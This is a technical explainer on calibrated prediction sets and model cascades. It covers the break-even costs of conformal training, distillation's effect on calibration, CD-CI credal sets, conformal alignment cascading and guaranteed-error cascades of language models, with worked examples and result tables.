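| What the retraining achieves | Saving per query | Queries needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The small model replaces the large one | 0.9 cents | 556,000 |
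| 0.88 fewer labels, checked by a person | 0.73 cents | 680,000 |
| 0.19 fewer labels, checked by a person | 0.16 cents | 3.2 million |
| 0.88 fewer labels, checked automatically | 0.0088 cents | 57 million |

The class-adaptive method reduces set size by 0.88 labels on ImageNet relative to the retrained baseline, and ConfTr reduces it by 0.19 labels on CIFAR-100 with the probability score.

At 1,000 queries a day, 556,000 queries take a year and a half, so a developer who replaces the base model every six months would never recover the cost. If finding good settings takes 20 runs at $5,000 each, the total is $100,000 and the break-even point rises to 11 million queries.

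The first row is also the most optimistic, because it requires retraining to close the whole gap between a small model and a large one. With tuned temperatures and RAPS, prediction sets on ImageNet averaged 5.00 labels for a ResNet18 and 3.56 for a ResNet50. The ResNet18's sets would have to shrink by 29% to match the ResNet50's, far more than the 6% to 7% reduction that conformal training typically achieves over a good alternative.

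Retraining should be compared with the best post-hoc method, since tuning a temperature takes minutes. If retraining shrinks the sets from 5.9 labels to 5.0 but a better score alone would shrink them to 5.1, then the $5,000 spent on retraining removes only 0.1 more labels.

### When the weights are not available

A developer who can reach a model only through an API cannot use conformal training, which needs to compute how each weight affects the loss. Some providers will fine-tune a copy of the model on labelled examples that the developer uploads, but they usually use their own loss.

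The rank-weighted loss is the easiest to imitate in this situation, because the rank only determines each example's weight. If the model ranks an example's true label fourth, the developer can include that example four times in the upload. The ranks change as the model improves, so the developer would have to recompute them and fine-tune again, perhaps several times. The developer would also need an interface that returns the model's ranking of the labels. Jia and colleagues did not test this version, so its benefit is unknown.

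Fine-tuning, like quantisation, changes the scores, so the developer must recalibrate afterwards on examples that were not uploaded for fine-tuning. The developer must also recalibrate when a provider updates its model.

If the provider offers no fine-tuning, the developer can still choose a better score and tune it, as long as the interface returns probabilities. The developer can also train a smaller model whose weights they control. This makes conformal training possible again, but it starts from a weaker base model.

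## Can a small and a large model be combined to save compute?

Combining a small and a large model saves compute if the small model is much cheaper to run and can handle enough inputs without help. Suppose a query costs 0.1 cents on the small model and 1 cent on the large one. If the small model sees every query and passes 30% of them on, the average cost is 0.4 cents. The difficulty is choosing which 30% to pass on so that the prediction sets the small model returns for the rest stay reliable.

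A design that needs less compute uses the large model only before deployment, to train or correct the small one. This can make the small model's confidence more accurate, but the main method with a guarantee has not yet been shown to produce smaller label sets.

### Training the small model on the large one's probabilities

Distillation trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities of a large one (the teacher). For each training input x, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

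$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \ln \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where p* is the large model's probability and p is the small model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The student learns more from these probabilities than from a bare label. If the teacher gives a photograph 0.70 for "cat", 0.28 for "dog" and 0.02 for "toad", the student also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than like a toad. The training inputs need no human labels.

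Running the teacher on a million training inputs at 1 cent each costs $10,000. If the student saves 0.9 cents per query, the developer recovers this after about 1.1 million queries, plus more to cover the cost of training the student.

Huang notes that distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. One reason is that a small student model cannot copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher is right on 90% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.9. If the student learns to be equally confident on those inputs but labels only 80% of them correctly, it is overconfident even though its probabilities resemble the teacher's.

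The teacher may also be overconfident. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions. It compared ordinary distillation with a version that trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the teacher's hidden layers and then uses the probe's probabilities to teach the student.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
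| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe on the teacher's hidden layers | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The ordinary student inherited most of the teacher's overconfidence, with a 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The probe's student had a gap of only 6 points and was slightly more accurate.

Other experiments show that good calibration can transfer from teacher to student. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) distilled image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with mixup, which blends training images. The student of a well-calibrated ConvNeXt-Large closely matched its teacher's accuracy and calibration. The student of an overconfident ResNet152V2 kept its teacher's accuracy and was better calibrated, probably because mixup discourages extreme confidence. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 17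 teachers and found that a teacher's calibration error predicted its student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did. A developer choosing a teacher should therefore check its calibration as well as its accuracy.

A student's confidence also depends on the form of the teacher's output. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students that learned from the teacher's full distribution matched its confidence when they were confident. Students that learned only from its top answers were overconfident at nearly every level, except with the largest teachers. This is a problem for developers whose interface to the teacher returns only text.

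If distillation helps a small model rank the labels better, its prediction sets should shrink, but the developer still has to set the conformal threshold on labelled examples.

### Correcting the small model after training

Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, leave the small model's weights unchanged and measure how far its output usually lies from the large model's. Their method, CD-CI, has four steps:

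1. Run both models on a collection of unlabelled inputs.
2. For each input, compute the divergence between the large model's distribution and the small model's.
3. Sort the divergences and take their conformal quantile, exactly as split conformal prediction does with scores. This number is the radius γ.
4. For a new input, run only the small model and return every probability distribution within γ of its output.

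The result is called a credal set. If the unlabelled inputs and the new one are exchangeable, the set contains the large model's distribution with probability at least 1 − α:

$$\Pr[\,p^*(\cdot \mid x) \in \Gamma(x)\,] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This is the usual rank argument, applied to divergences instead of scores. Calibrating on 1,000 inputs requires running each model 1,000 times, which costs $11 at the prices above, and it needs no human labels.

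Suppose a small model outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) over three labels, and the credal set has a radius of 0.05. The set includes (0.94, 0.05, 0.01), whose KL divergence from the output is 0.04, but not (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), whose divergence is 0.08. CD-CI can reduce the set to a single distribution. It first finds the lowest and highest probability each label has in the set, which are 0.92 and 1.00 for the first label and 0 and 0.055 for each of the others. It then picks the point the same fraction of the way along every range, choosing the fraction so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is about (0.954, 0.023, 0.023), which is less confident than the original output.

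Huang and colleagues find these ranges with a grid of candidate distributions or by random sampling. The number of points in a full grid grows too fast with the number of labels to be practical for 100 labels. Searching along one dimension per label takes less compute, and it works because the smallest change that moves one label's probability to a given value rescales all the others in proportion.

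The CD-CI experiments used two tasks with three labels each. The first was classifying airplane, automobile and bird images from CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the large model and Mini-VGG-8 as the small one. The second was SNLI, which involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used large and small versions of the language model DeBERTa-v3.

| Task | Accuracy of the large model | Cut in ECE against the small model | Cut in ECE against the Laplace approximation |
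|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three labels | 95.6% | about 4 points | about 3 points |
| SNLI | 91.6% | about 5 points | about 2 points |

With suitable settings, the small model lost no accuracy on the images. The gain on CIFAR-10 held for coverage targets from 85% to 92%. At higher targets, the credal set became so wide that both calibration and accuracy got worse. The developer also has to choose the type of divergence, and the best choice penalized giving probability to labels that the small model rates as unlikely somewhat more than KL does.

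The credal sets covered the large model's distribution about 90% of the time, as intended, even when the small model's accuracy was only 70%. As the small model improved, the sets took up less volume in the space of all possible distributions. Huang reports no label-set sizes, and with only three labels they could differ little. Huang presents CD-CI as a way for a small model to give informative prediction sets without calling the large one, but these tests do not measure that.

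To turn a credal set into a label set, one can choose labels that together have at least 90% of the probability under every distribution in the credal set. If the large model's probabilities were exactly right and the credal set contained them 90% of the time, the label set would cover the true label at least 81% of the time. These label sets would often be large, because they have to reach 90% even under the worst distribution within the radius.

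The other option is to build ordinary conformal sets from the corrected probabilities. These would have the usual guarantee, but better-calibrated probabilities often don't make the sets smaller, as the earlier tests of temperature scaling showed.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that a device could decline to answer when the credal set is too large. But the radius is the same for every input, so the size of the set depends only on the small model's output. An extreme output like 0.98 gives a small set whether or not the large model would give a similar output. This rule would therefore miss the small model's confident mistakes, which is also the main weakness of deferral by confidence.

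### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, the small model sees every input and the large model sees only the deferred ones. If the small model costs c₁ per query, the large one costs c₂, and d is the deferral rate, the average cost is

$$c_1 + d\,c_2.$$

With prices of 0.1 and 1 cent and 30% deferral, this is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 cents. A deferred query costs 1.1 cents, slightly more than sending it straight to the large model. The cascade is cheaper than using the large model alone only if

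$$d < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2},$$

which is 90% here. If the small model cost 0.5 cents instead, the limit would be 50%.

The cascade may also return larger sets, and someone has to check the extra labels. If the large model alone returns 2 labels and the cascade returns 2.4, the cascade saves 0.6 cents of compute but adds 0.4 labels to check. It is cheaper overall if checking a label costs less than 1.5 cents, which pays for about two seconds of a person's time at the earlier rate of $30 an hour.

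### Deferral by confidence

The simplest rule keeps an input if the small model's highest probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise defers it to the large model. The rule needs no extra computation, but it gives no guarantee unless the threshold comes from data. A threshold of 0.8 does not mean the model is right on 80% of the inputs it keeps. An overconfident model keeps too many inputs, and an underconfident one defers inputs it could have handled.

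*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a gate that decides, at each step of an agent's task, whether a small model should call a cloud model. Recalibrating the gate's confidence with temperature scaling or a similar method lowers its average calibration error (ECE) but does not bound the chance of a wrong routing decision. A conformal guarantee would require the steps to be exchangeable, but an agent's later steps usually depend on its earlier ones.

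A threshold chosen on labelled data can come with a guarantee. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model answers multiple-choice questions and states its confidence as a number. The developer uses held-out examples to correct these numbers, then picks a threshold with a certified limit on the error rate among the questions the model keeps, and a person answers the rest.

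### Conformal alignment cascading

Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, designed a cascade that returns prediction sets, with a small model on a local device and a large one in the cloud. The large model's set for an input is the smallest group of labels to which it assigns a total probability of at least 1 − α, such as 80%. The small model can build its sets with any method, including split conformal prediction.

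The method keeps an input only if the large model would probably accept the small model's set. Its measure of agreement is the alignment score, the total probability that the large model gives to the labels in the small model's set $\Gamma^e(x)$:

$$C^*(x) = \sum_{y \in \Gamma^e(x)} p^*(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the small model returns {B, D} for a hospital patient. If the large model gives B 0.70 and D 0.20, the score is their sum, 0.90, and the set passes the 80% requirement. If the large model gives them 0.40 and 0.20, the score is 0.60 and the set fails.

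Computing this score requires running the large model, which the cascade is meant to avoid. Before deployment, the developer therefore runs both models on some reference inputs and trains a predictor of the alignment score. In the experiments, the predictor's only input is the probability that the small model gives to its set. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but more inputs then go to the large model.

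The new inputs arrive in a batch, and the cascade processes them together:

1. Mix the m new inputs with n validation inputs whose true alignment scores are known.
2. Rank them all by predicted alignment score, lowest first.
3. Remove inputs one at a time from the bottom of the ranking.
4. After each removal, estimate the share of the remaining new inputs whose sets would fail.
5. Stop when the estimate is no higher than the tolerated share δ. The small model handles the new inputs that remain, and the large model handles the ones that were removed.

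The estimate in step 4 is

$$\frac{m}{n+1} \cdot \frac{1+V}{T},$$

where V is the number of remaining validation inputs that fail and T is the number of remaining new inputs. About V/n of all inputs both remain and fail, so a batch of m should contain about mV/n of them, and dividing by T gives their share. The added 1s guard against a lucky validation set.

The experiments use 500 validation inputs and batches of 100. With a tolerated failure share of 25%, the procedure might run like this:

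| New inputs remaining | Failing validation inputs remaining | Estimated share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 32.1% |
| 90 | 125 | 27.9% |
| 80 | 99 | 24.95%, so stop |

The small model then handles 80 inputs and the large model 20. If the validation and new inputs are exchangeable, the expected share of failures among the inputs the small model keeps is at most δ. The proof shows that, as inputs leave the ranking, the ratio of failing new inputs to failing validation inputs does not tend to rise, so stopping early does not invalidate this bound.

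The procedure works on a batch of inputs, which is a practical limitation. If a clinic treated each day's 100 patients as one batch, the first would wait until evening for an answer. The procedure can run on one patient at a time, but its guarantee is then weaker. It limits only the share of all patients whom the small model keeps and gives a failing set. A small model that kept 10% of patients and failed on all of them would still satisfy a 25% limit. Huang and colleagues leave guarantees for inputs that arrive one by one to future work.

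### Results on images, radio signals and telecom questions

The experiments compare this method with deferral by confidence on three tasks. The small model's sets must always hold 80% of the large model's probability, and the target share of kept inputs that meet this requirement varies from 60% to 95%.

| Task | Small model | Large model | Small model's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | ordinary WideResNet-40-2 | Bayesian WideResNet-40-2 | very overconfident |
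| Radio signals, 24 types | LSTM-DAE, about 15,000 parameters | TLDNN, about 277,000 parameters | worse than the large model's |
| TeleQnA, telecom exam questions | Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters | good, slightly underconfident |

On CIFAR-100, the small model alone could not meet strict targets. Even its best version, which adapts the conformal threshold to each input, met the requirement on only 71% of inputs when the sets had to contain 70% of the large model's probability, and on 79% when they had to contain 90%. Deferral by confidence often missed its target on both CIFAR-100 and the radio signals, while conformal alignment cascading met it on all three tasks.

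The type of prediction set the small model uses affects how often it defers. Larger sets hold more of the large model's probability, so more of them pass and fewer inputs go to the cloud. A small model that always returned every label would never defer. Deferral rates can therefore be compared only alongside set sizes.

The most striking savings were on TeleQnA. At a 75% target, conformal alignment cascading deferred about 60% less often than the confidence rule, but its sets were about 20% larger. The compute saved is less than 60%, because the small model still processes every question. Suppose the small model uses 1.5/7 as much compute as the large one, in line with their sizes, and deferral falls from 50% to 20%. Average compute then falls from 71% to 41% of what the large model alone would use, a saving of 42%.

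Plain confidence deferral also met its target on TeleQnA with a well-calibrated small model, but it deferred more questions than necessary. Its threshold was set by convention to the target share. For an underconfident model, that threshold is too high, so the rule defers many questions the model could answer. A developer could have used the same 500 validation examples to lower the threshold, which might have made the gap with the conformal method much smaller. The experiments show that using reference data to decide when to defer helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the conformal method itself.

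### Coverage of the truth or of the large model's opinion?

The main objection to this guarantee is that it measures coverage against the large model's probabilities, not the true labels. If the large model gives 95% to the wrong disease, the set containing only that disease passes. On TeleQnA, the large model's probabilities are the frequencies of ten sampled answers, so a set meets the 80% requirement when it contains at least eight of the ten, even if all ten are wrong.

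Huang and colleagues reply that their method requires the cascade's decision to be consistent with the one the large model would have supported, and makes no claim about the unknown distribution of true labels. They add that no method can guarantee useful sets with true conditional coverage without assumptions, but anyone with access to the large model can check their version.

The reply is fair, and the guarantee suits a developer who already trusts the large model and wants to replace most of its runs. It is less useful to a doctor, who wants to know how often the set contains the patient's disease. Even if the large model's probabilities were exactly right, a guarantee that 75% of sets hold at least 80% of the probability would imply only about 60% average coverage on the inputs that the small model keeps (0.75 × 0.80). Actual coverage would usually be higher, because many sets hold more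 than 80% and those that hold less can still contain the right answer.

A developer can use ordinary split conformal prediction to guarantee marginal coverage of the true label if the deferral rule is fixed in advance and depends only on the input. The small model, the rule and the large model then form one fixed scoring function, which the developer calibrates on labelled examples. Using separate thresholds for kept and deferred inputs gives a coverage guarantee for each group. With 1,000 labelled examples and 30% deferral, calibration takes 1,000 runs of the small model and about 300 of the large one, which costs $4 at the earlier prices.

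### Removing labels in stages

Another kind of cascade filters the labels that reach the stronger model, not the inputs. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, designed one for tasks with thousands of candidate labels, where a compute-intensive model would have to score each one separately. A model that needs less compute first calculates a conformal p-value for every label and removes the least plausible ones. A stronger model then scores only the remaining labels.

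Testing each label several times gives the true label more chances to be rejected by accident, so the thresholds have to be stricter. With two models and a 90% coverage target, the simplest correction removes a label only if one of its p-values is at most 0.05, instead of 0.10. The true label then has at most a 5% chance of removal at each stage and at most 10% overall, so the final prediction sets still contain it at least 90% of the time, even with early removals.

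Fisch and colleagues tested two-stage cascades for finding sentences that support or refute a claim and for screening molecules. In both, a quick method came first and a neural network second. They counted a prediction as correct if its set contained at least one acceptable answer. They report the number of p-values computed, which implies the share of candidates that reached the neural network:

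| Task | Target | Set size, neural network alone | Set size, cascade | Candidates that reached the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 99% | 17.8 | 18.0 | 84% |
| Sentences | 95% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 58% |
| Sentences | 90% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 46% |
| Molecules | 90% | 84.1 | 147.8 | 68% |
| Molecules | 80% | 42.7 | 62.1 | 58% |

For sentences at the 90% target, the cascade cut the neural network's computation by more than half and produced slightly smaller prediction sets, probably because the two models make different mistakes. For molecules, it cut computation by about a third, but its sets were 76% larger. The savings shrink at stricter targets because fewer labels can be removed safely.

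This design suits search problems and language models that have to score long answers one at a time. It does not help an ordinary image classifier, which scores all its labels in one pass.

### Language model cascades with guarantees

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 add statistical guarantees to cascades of language models. In *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026), each model answers a question 16 times, and an answer's score is one minus its share of the samples. If the small model's conformal set contains exactly one answer, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, it passes the question to the large model.

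Suppose the 16 samples for a four-option question are ten As, four Bs, one C and one D. A scores 6/16 = 0.375 and B scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.50, the set is {A} and the small model's answer is kept. With a threshold of 0.80, the set is {A, B} and the question goes to the large model.

The guarantee limits errors relative to the true answer. With two models calibrated to 90% coverage, the probability that the cascade accepts a set of one and the answer is wrong is at most 20%, because each model can contribute up to 10%. The bound falls to 10% if coverage does not drop among the questions that each model accepts, which split conformal prediction does not guarantee. With Llama models at a 90% target, the sets missed the right answer in 13.0% of cases on MedMCQA, a medical exam, and 12.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, both above 10% but well below 20%.

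The cascade's savings depend heavily on the benchmark. The table uses the acceptance rates for the Llama models at the 90% target. The third column uses the paper's large-to-small price ratio of 2.7, and the last column assumes a ratio of 10.

| Benchmark | Questions the small model kept | Cost relative to the large model alone, price ratio 2.7 | Same, price ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading) | 95.6% | 41% | 14% |
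| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.6% | 51% | 24% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 72.8% | 64% | 37% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.3% | 106% | 79% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 22.0% | 115% | 88% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 0% | 137% | 110% |

At the paper's prices, the cascade costs more than the large model alone on the last three benchmarks. The break-even acceptance rate is 37%, and Dou and colleagues recommend measuring the rate during calibration and using only the large model if it is lower.

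The 0% on MMLU-Pro arises because the method gives the maximum score of 1 to any option the model never sampled. If the model fails to sample the right answer on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the threshold at a 90% target becomes 1 and every set contains every option. The threshold also seems to have reached 1 at a 95% target on seven of the eight Llama benchmarks in the coverage test, where the sets always contained the right answer. A developer who wants to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with two models has to calibrate each at 95%, which may send every question to the large model. More samples or access to the model's probabilities would make the scores finer.

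The method was more accurate than the best simple rule in 49 of 72 combinations of benchmark and model family, tied in 6 and was less accurate in 17. The simple rules deferred questions based on agreement between samples, the samples' entropy, or at random. The comparison used the test results to pick the best settings for both the method and the simple rules, so a developer should not expect either set of accuracies in practice. The worst loss was 4.5 percentage points, for Microsoft's Phi models on the exam benchmark AGI-Eval, where the small model's answers varied so much that the cascade deferred every question.

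Developers can also accept slightly larger sets from the small model. On MMLU, letting the Llama cascade accept sets of up to three options cut average compute from 2.86 to 1.34 times that of the small model, but lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. The cascade returns only the most frequent answer in the set. Returning the whole set would preserve coverage but leave the user with up to three options to choose from.

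C3PO, a 2025 method by Valkanas and colleagues, limits the probability that a query costs more than a set budget, but gives no guarantee about errors. RACER calibrates a router that picks a set of models for each query, and limits how often none of the models in the set can give an acceptable answer.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of all queries that get an accepted wrong answer, and divides this limit among the models in the cascade. If the second model accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, its error rate on those 10 is 20%, but it uses only two percentage points of the overall limit. At most one model accepts each query, so the models' shares add up to the overall share, and a developer can see which model exceeds its part of the limit.

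They tested a three-model cascade on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text). Compared with a method that controls only the total, their method had a rate of accepted errors 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points lower and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate. On HellaSwag, it also cost 30% less.

These results use an overall limit of 45%, so the guarantee allows almost half of all queries to get an accepted wrong answer. When no model accepts a query, the cascade returns the most confident response so far, and mistakes in these responses do not count towards the limit. A developer comparing such guarantees has to check whether an error rate refers to all queries, to accepted answers or to one model's share, because a 10% error rate means something different in each case.
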